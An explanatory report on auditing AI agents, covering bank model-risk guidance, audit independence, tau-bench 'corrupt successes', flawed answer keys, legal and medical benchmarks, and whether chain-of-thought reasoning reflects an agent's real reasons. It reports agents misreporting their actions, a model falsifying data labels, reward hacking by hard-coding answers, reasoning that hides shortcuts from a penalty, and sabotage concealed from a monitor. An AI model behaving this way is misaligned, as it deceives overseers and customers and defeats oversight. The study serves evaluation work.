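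Under the guidance, the quality of the review matters more than the reviewers' place in the organisation. This directly challenges the view that auditors must be outsiders, and Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculation provides some support for this challenge. A bank's own experts can also see systems and data that an outside auditor might never get. But they are in a weaker position when the bank's managers don't want to hear their findings, which is why the guidance also calls for reviewers to have influence and independence.

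A footnote in this guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls. The guidance also excludes software that only follows fixed rules. If a bank's lending agent used a language model to gather documents, a conventional model to calculate a credit score and a fixed rule to refuse low scores, the guidance would cover only the credit-scoring model.

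Even for that model, the guidance isn't enforceable, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC, which supervises national banks, said in a bulletin issued the same day, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

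Other officials want closer supervision. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, now have a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In October, banking regulators were also stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*).

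### Cost, confidentiality and fees

Outside audits can be expensive, especially for a small company. Simulated refunds are cheap to run, but someone has to write realistic cases, read disputed traces and understand the fare rules. An annual audit may also become outdated within weeks if the airline edits the agent's instructions. Companies on the same platform could share the cost, as New York allows, but a shared audit might miss a mistake in one airline's own instructions. A reasonable compromise would be a thorough audit of the platform, followed by a shorter test of each company's version after every important change. Regulators could also reserve the strictest audits for agents that can do serious harm.

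An auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, so confidentiality need not keep the auditor out of the airline. Access to suppliers' technology is harder to get. In New York, employers and their auditors typically had no direct access to the inner workings or training data of vendors' tools. Ghanem and Al-Bander's limit of 1 for undisclosed technology would at least show customers that a supplier had refused to disclose it. Better evidence can also require a company to keep more personal data for longer, so Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend protecting only the records the auditor's opinion depends on.

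Publishing audits creates a further problem if companies fear that an honest report will be used against them in court. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them in one place. This would stop employers from quietly replacing a bad report, but it wouldn't make them more willing to commission an audit. Wright and colleagues note that no federal agency has offered employers legal protection for publishing their results.

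The most serious objection is that the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports too many faults may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor in New York awarded "passes" even when most applicants' demographic data was missing. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

There is good experimental evidence from another field that this can be fixed. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system in a two-year trial, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2013. They randomly assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the auditors' measurements.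 These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the source of the fee and how much from the repeat measurements. Measuring smoke a second time is also easier than repeating an agent's decision. But a regulator could copy most of the design by assigning auditors to airlines, paying the auditors from a levy on the industry and giving a second auditor a sample of the same traces. Ghanem and Al-Bander say auditors that independent "barely exist" for AI agents.

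## Does a passing score show that the agent followed the rules?

An airline can rely on test scores only if an agent that passes has also followed the policy. τ-bench doesn't guarantee this, since an agent can skip the identity check and still pass. People who want records and audits suspect that agents often pass while breaking the rules. Researchers have measured how often this happens in simulated conversations, and have also found tests that fail agents for following the rules.

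### Successes that hide violations

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a run a corrupt success if it reaches the correct result but the agent broke a rule or misinformed the customer on the way. All three work for Amadeus, which supplies booking software to airlines. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks, with four attempts at each task, and applied four integrity checks to every run:

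| Check | What it compares | How the refund agent could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions and the policy | It pays before the passenger agrees |
| Policy faithfulness | What the agent says about the rules and the policy | It says she has 48 hours to claim, not 24 |
| Execution consistency | What the agent says it did and its tool calls | It says it has emailed a receipt but never sent one |
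| Data faithfulness | The facts it gives and what its tools returned | It names the wrong card |

Two more checks cover whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered her direct questions. A run counts as a proper success only if it passes all six:

U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

U is τ-bench's own score, and the other terms are the six checks, in the order given above. Each is either 1 or 0.

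Suppose the airline's agent pays the $240 correctly and then writes: "I've found your booking, refunded $240 to your card and emailed you a receipt." The message makes three claims about the agent's actions. The trace contains a booking lookup and a refund, but no call to the email tool. Execution consistency requires every claim to match a call, so I_ec is 0. The database is correct and the agent passes the other five checks, so

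U′ = 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0

τ-bench alone would have given this run full marks.

The checks removed between 27% and 78% of the successes:

| Model and setting | Success rate | After the checks | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 | pass^4 after the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
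| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

Even GPT-5 handled only 24% of the shop's tasks properly in all four attempts. The checks also changed the ranking in the shop, where Mistral's model beat Kimi on τ-bench's score but did worse than Kimi once the corrupt successes were removed.

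Some of these runs would have caused real trouble. In one, Mistral's model quoted a passenger $69 for a cabin upgrade he had asked for. After he agreed, it charged his gift card $209 and only then told him that amount. The run passed because the final booking was correct. In another, a passenger claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed a regular membership, but still described her as a Gold member in its handover note to staff. That run passed because the database hadn't changed.

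An agent can also pass because it fails to do what it promised. Mistral's model offered to move three passengers to business class for an extra $474, but it had mistaken one passenger's fare for the total. The customer accepted, and the conversation ended before the agent had changed anything. The correct outcome was to leave the booking unchanged, so the agent passed.

GPT-5 graded all the runs, including its own, after reading the policy, the correct answer and the whole transcript. Cao and colleagues then read all 131 airline runs that it had marked as corrupt successes, and agreed with the label on 124. They don't report a similar check of the runs it had cleared, so the true share of corrupt successes could be higher.

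The 27–78% range is nevertheless a poor estimate of how often agents break rules, because it covers much more than rule-breaking. One agent told a customer that a basic economy ticket can't be changed, without mentioning that the customer could upgrade the cabin. That run was scored as a failure, the same as the one with the $209 charge. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the checks don't account for severity, and suggest weighting violations by risk.

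Their case counts allow a narrower estimate for the airline, where 13 of GPT-5's roughly 120 successes (11%) failed the policy compliance check. The rate was about 15% for Kimi and 29% for Mistral's model. Some of these failures are still minor, such as handing a customer to staff unnecessarily. τ-bench's customers also often push for things the policy forbids, so an airline with easier requests might see fewer violations.

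Newer models probably do better. In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of airline runs. But their AI judge checked for only four kinds of violation and would not have counted a false statement about the baggage rules.

Some testers now include rule-breaking in the score. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, introduced a test with 657 office tasks in fields such as finance, sales and customer support. An agent gets partial credit for the objectives it completes, but any violation of a task's safeguards reduces its score for that task to zero. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on average. It completed every objective without a violation in 41.6% of the tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 32.1%. The airline would learn more from the share of tasks completed in full without a violation, since a passenger needs the whole refund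 handled properly.

### When the answer key is wrong

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed τ-bench's tasks one by one and found that some of the official answers broke the policy. In one airline task, a passenger complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel it. The policy allows compensation for a delay only after a change or cancellation, but the official answer required the agent to send a $150 certificate. An agent could therefore pass the task only by breaking the policy.

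In one shop task, the answer key required the agent to exchange an item for an identical one, although the policy requires a different version. Other keys accepted only one of several valid outcomes. To pass one task, for example, the agent had to book a passenger with no checked bags, although the passenger was entitled to three free ones.

The instructions for simulated customers also lacked necessary detail in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when she had two on file and the answer key accepted only one. Cuadron and colleagues estimated that, because of these problems, even a perfect agent could score at most about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks.

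This is the audit that led Rabanser and colleagues to drop 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answers, completed the vague instructions and tested three models on both versions. Each airline result is the average of three runs:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |

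GPT-5 went from last place to first on the corrected tasks, so an airline that chose its model by the original scores would have rejected the one that did best. Part of the gain may come from the clearer instructions, which made some tasks easier as well as fairer. The shop results changed much less, with GPT-5 rising from 77.1% to 81.4%.

Errors in the answer key also distort other measures of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 airline tasks with results on the 26 sound ones. Calibration improved the most on the sound tasks, which makes sense because an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Safety scores also rose for nearly all agents, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

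The simulated customers also cause errors. In one of the runs that Cao and colleagues examined, a passenger with a family emergency wanted to cancel a nonrefundable ticket. GPT-5 correctly refused and found her a new flight. She told it to book the flight, but the customer model ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking. The agent passed only because the database was unchanged, and it would have failed if it had made the booking, which the policy allows.

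Faulty answer keys may also have affected the corrupt-success results. The success counts are consistent with using all 50 airline tasks, including those with wrong answers, and the AI judge saw the official answers when it graded. But GPT-5 and Mistral's model each had almost the same share of corrupt successes in the shop tasks as in the airline tasks, even though far fewer of the shop answers were wrong, so faulty keys are unlikely to explain most of the violations.

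A score can also be too high because the agent had access to the test. In December 2025, Princeton researchers removed one agent's results from their *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's instructions contained examples from the test set. Developers of τ-bench have since repaired some tasks, and Barres, who works on the benchmark, says the version released on 18 March 2026 included fixes contributed by users. An airline that compares scores from before and after that date may be comparing results on different tasks.

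### From an airline's policy to a bank's

Even a sound test covers only the kinds of work it includes. The airline policy in τ-bench fits into the agent's instructions, but a real company may spread its rules over hundreds of documents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a version of τ-bench for an invented bank with 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens in all. Each of its 97 tasks requires between one and 33 tool calls and information from an average of 18.6 documents.

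The agent also has to discover many of its tools, because only the documents mention them. In one task, a customer has lost a wallet and asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the bank's rules and the card's recent transactions require the agent to cancel it instead. An agent that freezes the card leaves the wrong entry in the database and fails. The outcome reveals this violation because the task tests a rule that affects the final record.

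Two reviewers who hadn't written the tasks checked each answer and worked through at least one correct solution. After the main experiments, Shi and colleagues reviewed the runs for unintended shortcuts. Because of these checks, low scores are less likely to be due to faulty answer keys than in the original airline test.

Scores were very low at first. In March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks on a single attempt, and no model completed more than 13.4% of them in all four attempts. Finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents those documents directly, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, still completed only 39.7% of the tasks.

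Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports in its update *τ-knowledge* (2026) that GPT-5.5 scored 37.4% on a single attempt and 20.6% when it had to succeed on all four attempts. Sierra says leading models routinely exceed 80% on a single attempt in the older airline, shop and telecom tests. A high score on the airline's policy is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will handle a bank's. Some agents did everything the customer wanted but failed because they added something she hadn't asked for, such as a fraud dispute alongside a replacement card.

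Qwen3.8 Max has the latest leading score, 51.3%, on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page. Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 are less than a point behind. Artificial Analysis runs the test separately from Sierra, so differences in set-up may explain part of the increase. It also dropped the test from its main index in September, and its ranking may not include the newest models. Still, the best score has doubled in less than a year, which suggests that the gap between the banking and airline scores may not last long.

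### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Lawyers had an early chance to compare vendors' promises with independent results. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its research tool, as quoted in the preprint of *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). The tool retrieves legal documents before it answers, which is supposed to stop the model from inventing cases.

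Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, the published version, tested such tools on more than 200 legal questions. They had registered their plan in advance, so they couldn't choose a convenient analysis after seeing the answers. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. The results for the two best-known products appear in LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024):

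| Tool | Correct | Hallucinated | Incomplete or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% |

LexisNexis promised less than many buyers probably realised. A citation can link to a real case that doesn't support the claim, and a test that only checks whether the case exists would pass it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should check whether the source supports the claim, including whether the case applies in the right jurisdiction and was good law on the relevant date. This is the legal counterpart of checking an agent's procedure as well as its result.

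LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* praises the study but calls it outdated, and criticises people who still cite it against vendors in 2026. The criticism is fair if those people use the 17% and 33% figures to describe today's products. However, the study does not appear to have been rerun on the current versions, so nobody outside the companies can say how much the products have improved.

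A later test gave better results for other products. In October 2025 the benchmarking company Vals AI used 200 questions on US law to compare three legal tools and ChatGPT with lawyers who did the research by hand. All four AI products matched or beat the lawyers and scored within four points of one another, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing, so the test can't show whether Lexis+ AI or Westlaw has improved.

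Legal agents now do longer tasks than answering questions, and their scores depend heavily on how the tester counts mistakes. In results that Vals AI published for a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the individual criteria but met every criterion in only 27.1% of the tasks. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the figures were 94.6% and 16.3%. The lower figures matter more to a client who needs a complete and correct document, though some of the missed criteria may be trivial.

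Mistakes also continue to reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. A failure rate can't be calculated from these cases because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) notes that most incidents reported by then involved consumer chatbots rather than commercial research tools.

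### A sepsis alert in a new hospital

Medicine has an older example of a score that didn't carry over. Epic, whose patient-record software many US hospitals use, sold a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was prediction software, not an agent. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for it. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so guessing gets 0.5.

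Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They found an AUC of only 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It raised an alert in 18% of all stays (about 6,900), and only 843 of those involved sepsis. Staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

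Epic objected that the researchers hadn't allowed for the adjustments hospitals make before they use the model. In 2022 the company began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data. That advice supports local testing, because it implies that a figure from one group of hospitals may not hold in another.

### Comparing tests with real use

Before Doctronic launched its prescription agent in Utah, it gave the state results from 500 urgent-care cases, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the doctors' in 99.2%, as *Politico* reported in January 2026. In the pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of the agent's renewal recommendations. Urgent care and renewals are different tasks, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the agent did worse with real patients than in the test. But the state had little other evidence, and the earlier figure would have poorly predicted how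 often physicians would want more information.

A larger experiment suggests one reason scores may not hold when people use a model. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 34.5%, no better than those who used a search engine or other usual methods. Some left out important symptoms, and others didn't follow the model's advice.

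In the same study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues also replaced the people with simulated patients. The simulated patients did better than the people and poorly predicted where people would struggle. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But τ-bench also uses simulated customers, so an airline should expect some failures with real passengers that never occurred in the test.

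Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) reported on a workshop of more than 40 experts in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* They still listed how to predict real-world performance as a subject for future research, and warned that the basis for certifying agents remains uncertain if benchmark scores don't predict how agents behave in use.

A study of several deployers could answer the question for one field. For example, ten airlines could test their refund agents before launch and record both the τ-bench score and the share of runs that fail the policy compliance check. After launch, independent reviewers would check a random sample of 2,000 real refunds from each airline against its written policy. If an agent broke the policy in 1% of its test runs and behaves the same way in use, the reviewers should find about 11 to 29 violations in that airline's sample.

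If the agents with higher τ-bench scores consistently broke fewer rules with real passengers, airlines could reasonably rely on outcome scores. If agents with similar scores had very different violation rates, airlines would also need to test whether agents follow the procedure, and if those results didn't predict violations either, they would have to keep reviewing real refunds. Reviewers could identify violations only if the logs recorded the identity checks and the passengers' consent, so even a result in favour of outcome scores would depend on those records.

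## Do an agent's stated reasons show why it acted?

Suppose the airline's agent refuses a refund and writes, "I checked your booking. You have a Saver fare, so I can't refund it." The log shows whether the agent looked up the booking, and the booking record shows which fare the passenger bought. Neither shows that the fare was the reason for the refusal. The agent might have refused because the passenger had complained twice before, in which case it might also have refused to refund a Flex ticket.

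A log can show that an agent's claim about its actions is false, such as a claim that it sent a receipt when it didn't. Newer models still make false claims. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the outside evaluator Apollo Research reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 simulated runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When questioned afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims. An investigator could detect them by comparing the labels with the data.

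Testing a claim about an agent's motive requires an experiment, because the claim implies that the agent would have acted differently if the facts had been different. The motive may not matter much for a single refund, since refusing to refund a Saver ticket is correct whatever caused the refusal. It matters when a rule forbids deciding on certain grounds, such as an applicant's sex, or when the airline wants to know how the agent will treat the next passenger.

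### Changing one fact and reading the reasons

Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what caused the decision. They usually test this by planting a hint or changing one fact, then checking whether the decision changes and whether the reasoning mentions the hint or the changed fact.

The airline could take 400 doubtful refund requests and run each one twice, the second time with a note in the passenger's profile that she has complained before. Suppose the agent refuses 60 requests with the note that it granted without it, and its reasoning mentions the complaints in 15 of them. The acknowledgement rate is

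15 / 60 = 25%

Some of those decisions would have changed anyway, because agents don't always act the same way twice. If the airline runs the original requests twice and 20 go from granted to refused, the note probably caused only about 40 of the 60 changes. If all 15 mentions were among those 40, the rate would be 37.5%.

This test detects only one kind of unfaithful reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three kinds, each with its own test:

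- The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it. Planted hints can reveal this.
- The model needs to write something in order to reach the answer, but the words don't describe how it gets there. Testers delete or alter steps and see whether the answer changes as expected.
- The model hides information in its choice of words. Testers reword the text without changing its apparent meaning and see whether the model does worse.

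Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes results for all three.

### Results since 2025

In 2025 Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known hint study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. One was a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Later papers often quote lower figures. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives 1–20%, which fits many individual settings but not these averages.

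How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the hint. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of their hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the same training in reasoning. In a study cited in *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An airline could not learn from any single figure in these tests how often its agent omits the real reason for a refusal.

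A model's stated reasons can misrepresent why it gave an answer even when testers haven't planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that some models, when asked ordinary yes-or-no questions, gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and a different argument for each.

Newer models follow planted hints less often, which leaves testers with fewer cases to study. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

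NSG = (Acc_with − Acc_without) / (1 − Acc_without)

Acc_with and Acc_without are the shares of correct predictions with and without the explanation. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 0.30.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped five models predict its choices, with scores from 11% to 37%. But in 6–9% of cases, the stronger models' explanations misled all five predictors. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the testers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, although its explanation implied that it would continue.

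These scores show that explanations are useful, but less clearly that they reflect a model's own reasons. Mayne and colleagues tested models from five families, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and also replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, this lowered the score only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The replacement explanations were therefore almost 90% as useful as the models' own, and the share was higher still for the other four families. The models' own explanations scored consistently higher, so they do seem to contain some information about the models' own reasons, but most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply.

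The most detailed evidence on a recent model is OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In one test, a health question included the patient's opinion, and a second model judged from the reasoning whether that opinion had influenced the answer. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the model's reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. This happened more than with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, even when the two models' reasoning was equally long. However, Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so a reader could learn more about the opinion's influence from Astra's replies than from Sol's.

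In most of the other tests where Astra did worse, it did so mainly because it wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when it wrote at length. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic and Google have raised similar concerns about their newest models, although Anthropic finds less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models in internal audits.

### Patients and job applicants

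Medicine has more of these tests than any other specialised field, though most use exam questions. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) examined several commercial models and found that their medical explanations were often plausible but only weakly connected to their answers. The models followed planted hints, and Claude acknowledged them about half the time. When the testers masked steps that a model had cited, its answer often stayed the same. This suggests that those steps hadn't caused the answer, although a capable model might have worked out a missing step itself.

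Doctors in the same study rated some models' explanations higher than others', while laypeople rated them all about equally. A patient may therefore have little chance of noticing a flaw in a fluent explanation.

A model can answer correctly and still give an unfaithful explanation. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that, on 150 medical exam questions, explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than explanations of incorrect ones. This may be because a model can recall the answer to a familiar question without using the concepts it cites. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning. The closest it found to a test of faithfulness removes one reasoning step at a time, but it covers only multiple-choice questions, whereas doctors have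 to list possible diagnoses without preset options.

*MEDEQUALQA* (2025) changed only the patient's pronouns in medical cases and found that the stated reasoning could shift even when the diagnosis stayed the same. The test measured how similar the explanations were, so it doesn't show whether any of them gave the real reasons for the diagnosis.

Many hiring studies measure models' decisions but don't examine their stated reasons. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), for example, cites a test in which seven of ten models were biased against male candidates in at least one industry. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks examined both decisions and reasons. When they gave models realistic details about the employer and told them to be selective, interview rates for otherwise identical applicants differed by up to 12 percentage points by race or sex, in favour of Black and female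 candidates. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias.

Such a bias is almost impossible to find by reading refusals one at a time. Suppose a hiring agent invites 500 of 1,000 applicants with women's names but only 420 when the same applications carry men's names. Of the 580 applicants it refuses under men's names, it would have refused about 500 under women's names too, so "not enough experience" may be the true reason for most of them. The other 80 get the same kind of letter, so nobody can tell from the letters which ones they are. The employer can find the bias only by comparing decisions across many applications.

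Mayne and colleagues tested models that predicted people's incomes from census data. The models' explanations were no more misleading about the effects of race, sex or age than about other facts, so the study did not find that explanations generally hid social bias. The explanations were more often misleading about education and occupation, which suggests that models struggle to describe how they weigh complicated evidence. Published tests of this kind are hard to find for lending and legal research, even though US lenders must give applicants the actual reasons for a refusal.

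### Training that hides the behaviour

Developers train models by scoring each attempt at a task and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models sometimes find shortcuts, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers without solving the problem. Developers may be tempted to give a lower score to reasoning that includes "I'll just hard-code the answers".

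Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 60% of the time and a shortcut always passes. A pass earns 1 point, and the developer deducts 0.5 if the reasoning mentions the shortcut:

| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning mentions | 0.5 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention | 1 |

Without the deduction, a shortcut would earn 1 point whether or not the model mentioned it in its reasoning. The deduction makes the unmentioned shortcut score highest, so training makes it more common. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the model only has to leave out the shortcut by chance in some early attempts, which then score better than the rest.

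Google found this pattern in one of its training runs, where a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while wording about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

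If the model had taken 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would have concluded that the model was improving.

This was one small run that didn't produce a released model. But in a similar run where the scoring system had no access to the reasoning, the amount of wording about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

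Avoiding direct training pressure on a model's reasoning may not be enough to make that reasoning a reliable account of why the model acted. In the 2025 Anthropic study, researchers also trained models on tasks where following a hint earned a high score. The models learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time, although nobody had penalised them for mentioning it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning either, yet Astra follows instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, far better than earlier models. In reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, it succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is still investigating why.

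A deployer could create a similar problem without training a model. If the airline's auditors flagged every refusal whose reasoning mentioned past complaints, and staff edited the agent's instructions until the flags stopped, the agent might still refuse customers because of their complaints but no longer mention them. The airline would have to repeat the experiment with the profile note to find out.

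Some training methods may make a model's stated reasons more faithful to why it acted. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) rewards reasoning that lets another model predict what the first would do in a changed case. After this training, a model that had silently agreed with a user's opinion wrote that it was deferring to the user. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that training models to reason more briefly doesn't always make their reasoning less informative.

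### Tasks that require written reasoning

People who want to keep relying on stated reasoning can reasonably reply that most hint tests use questions a model can answer without writing anything down, so the reasoning it writes may play no part in its answer. If a task is too hard for that, the model has to work through it in the text, where others can read it. For example, an agent that checks whether Medicaid will pay for a patient's fifth drug test may have to list the earlier tests, count the days between them and apply the limit for the patient's group in its written reasoning, where a miscount should be visible.

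OpenAI's tests support this. When testers told Astra to sabotage a task and hide the sabotage from a monitor, it sometimes succeeded. But it didn't seem able to use unrelated text to conceal reasoning that the task required. OpenAI concludes that the risk may largely be limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning.

That limit offers less protection as models improve, because Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. Britain's AI Security Institute suggests that the length of task a model can manage without it may have grown about tenfold. In one of OpenAI's examples, the testers asked Astra to identify a historical official but to think about something else. Its written reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk, and its answer was correct. A current model can probably refuse a refund on a Saver fare without written reasoning, so the reply gives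 the airline little reassurance about its most common decisions.

A model may also need written reasoning for one part of a decision but not for another. The billing agent's text could show every date correctly without revealing that a note about the patient's past addiction had made the agent stricter. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) provides some evidence that reasoning can omit an influence on the answer even when the model needs that reasoning to reach it. Two small models gave the hinted answer to some questions only when they reasoned first, and a monitor that read their reasoning missed the hint's influence in some of these cases. It isn't clear whether this happens in larger models.

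### What would settle the question

The airline would need to test its own agent on its own cases, with the agent's actual instructions and tools, because exam questions can't settle whether a particular agent's stated reasons show why it acted. It could take several hundred past requests and change one fact at a time, including facts that should matter, such as the fare, and facts that shouldn't, such as the passenger's name or past complaints. It would run each version many times to separate real effects from chance. Reviewers who didn't know which fact had changed would then list the reasons the agent gave.

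The test should check both whether an agent omitted a fact that changed its decision and whether it cited one that made no difference. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reports a similar test of four models that had to decide whether to go ahead with a deployment. When a model had justified its choice by expected value, a targeted change to the case reversed the decision as predicted 59–88% of the time, depending on the model. Some other changes had a large effect on decisions but didn't appear in the explanations.

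Suppose the changes altered about 300 decisions, and the agent named the decisive fact in every one. The airline could then be 95% confident that the agent omits the real reason less than 1% of the time in such cases, and could reasonably treat the agent's reasons as evidence. If the agent often omitted the decisive fact, the airline would have to rely on readable rules and comparisons across many cases. The airline would also have to repeat the test after every change of model.

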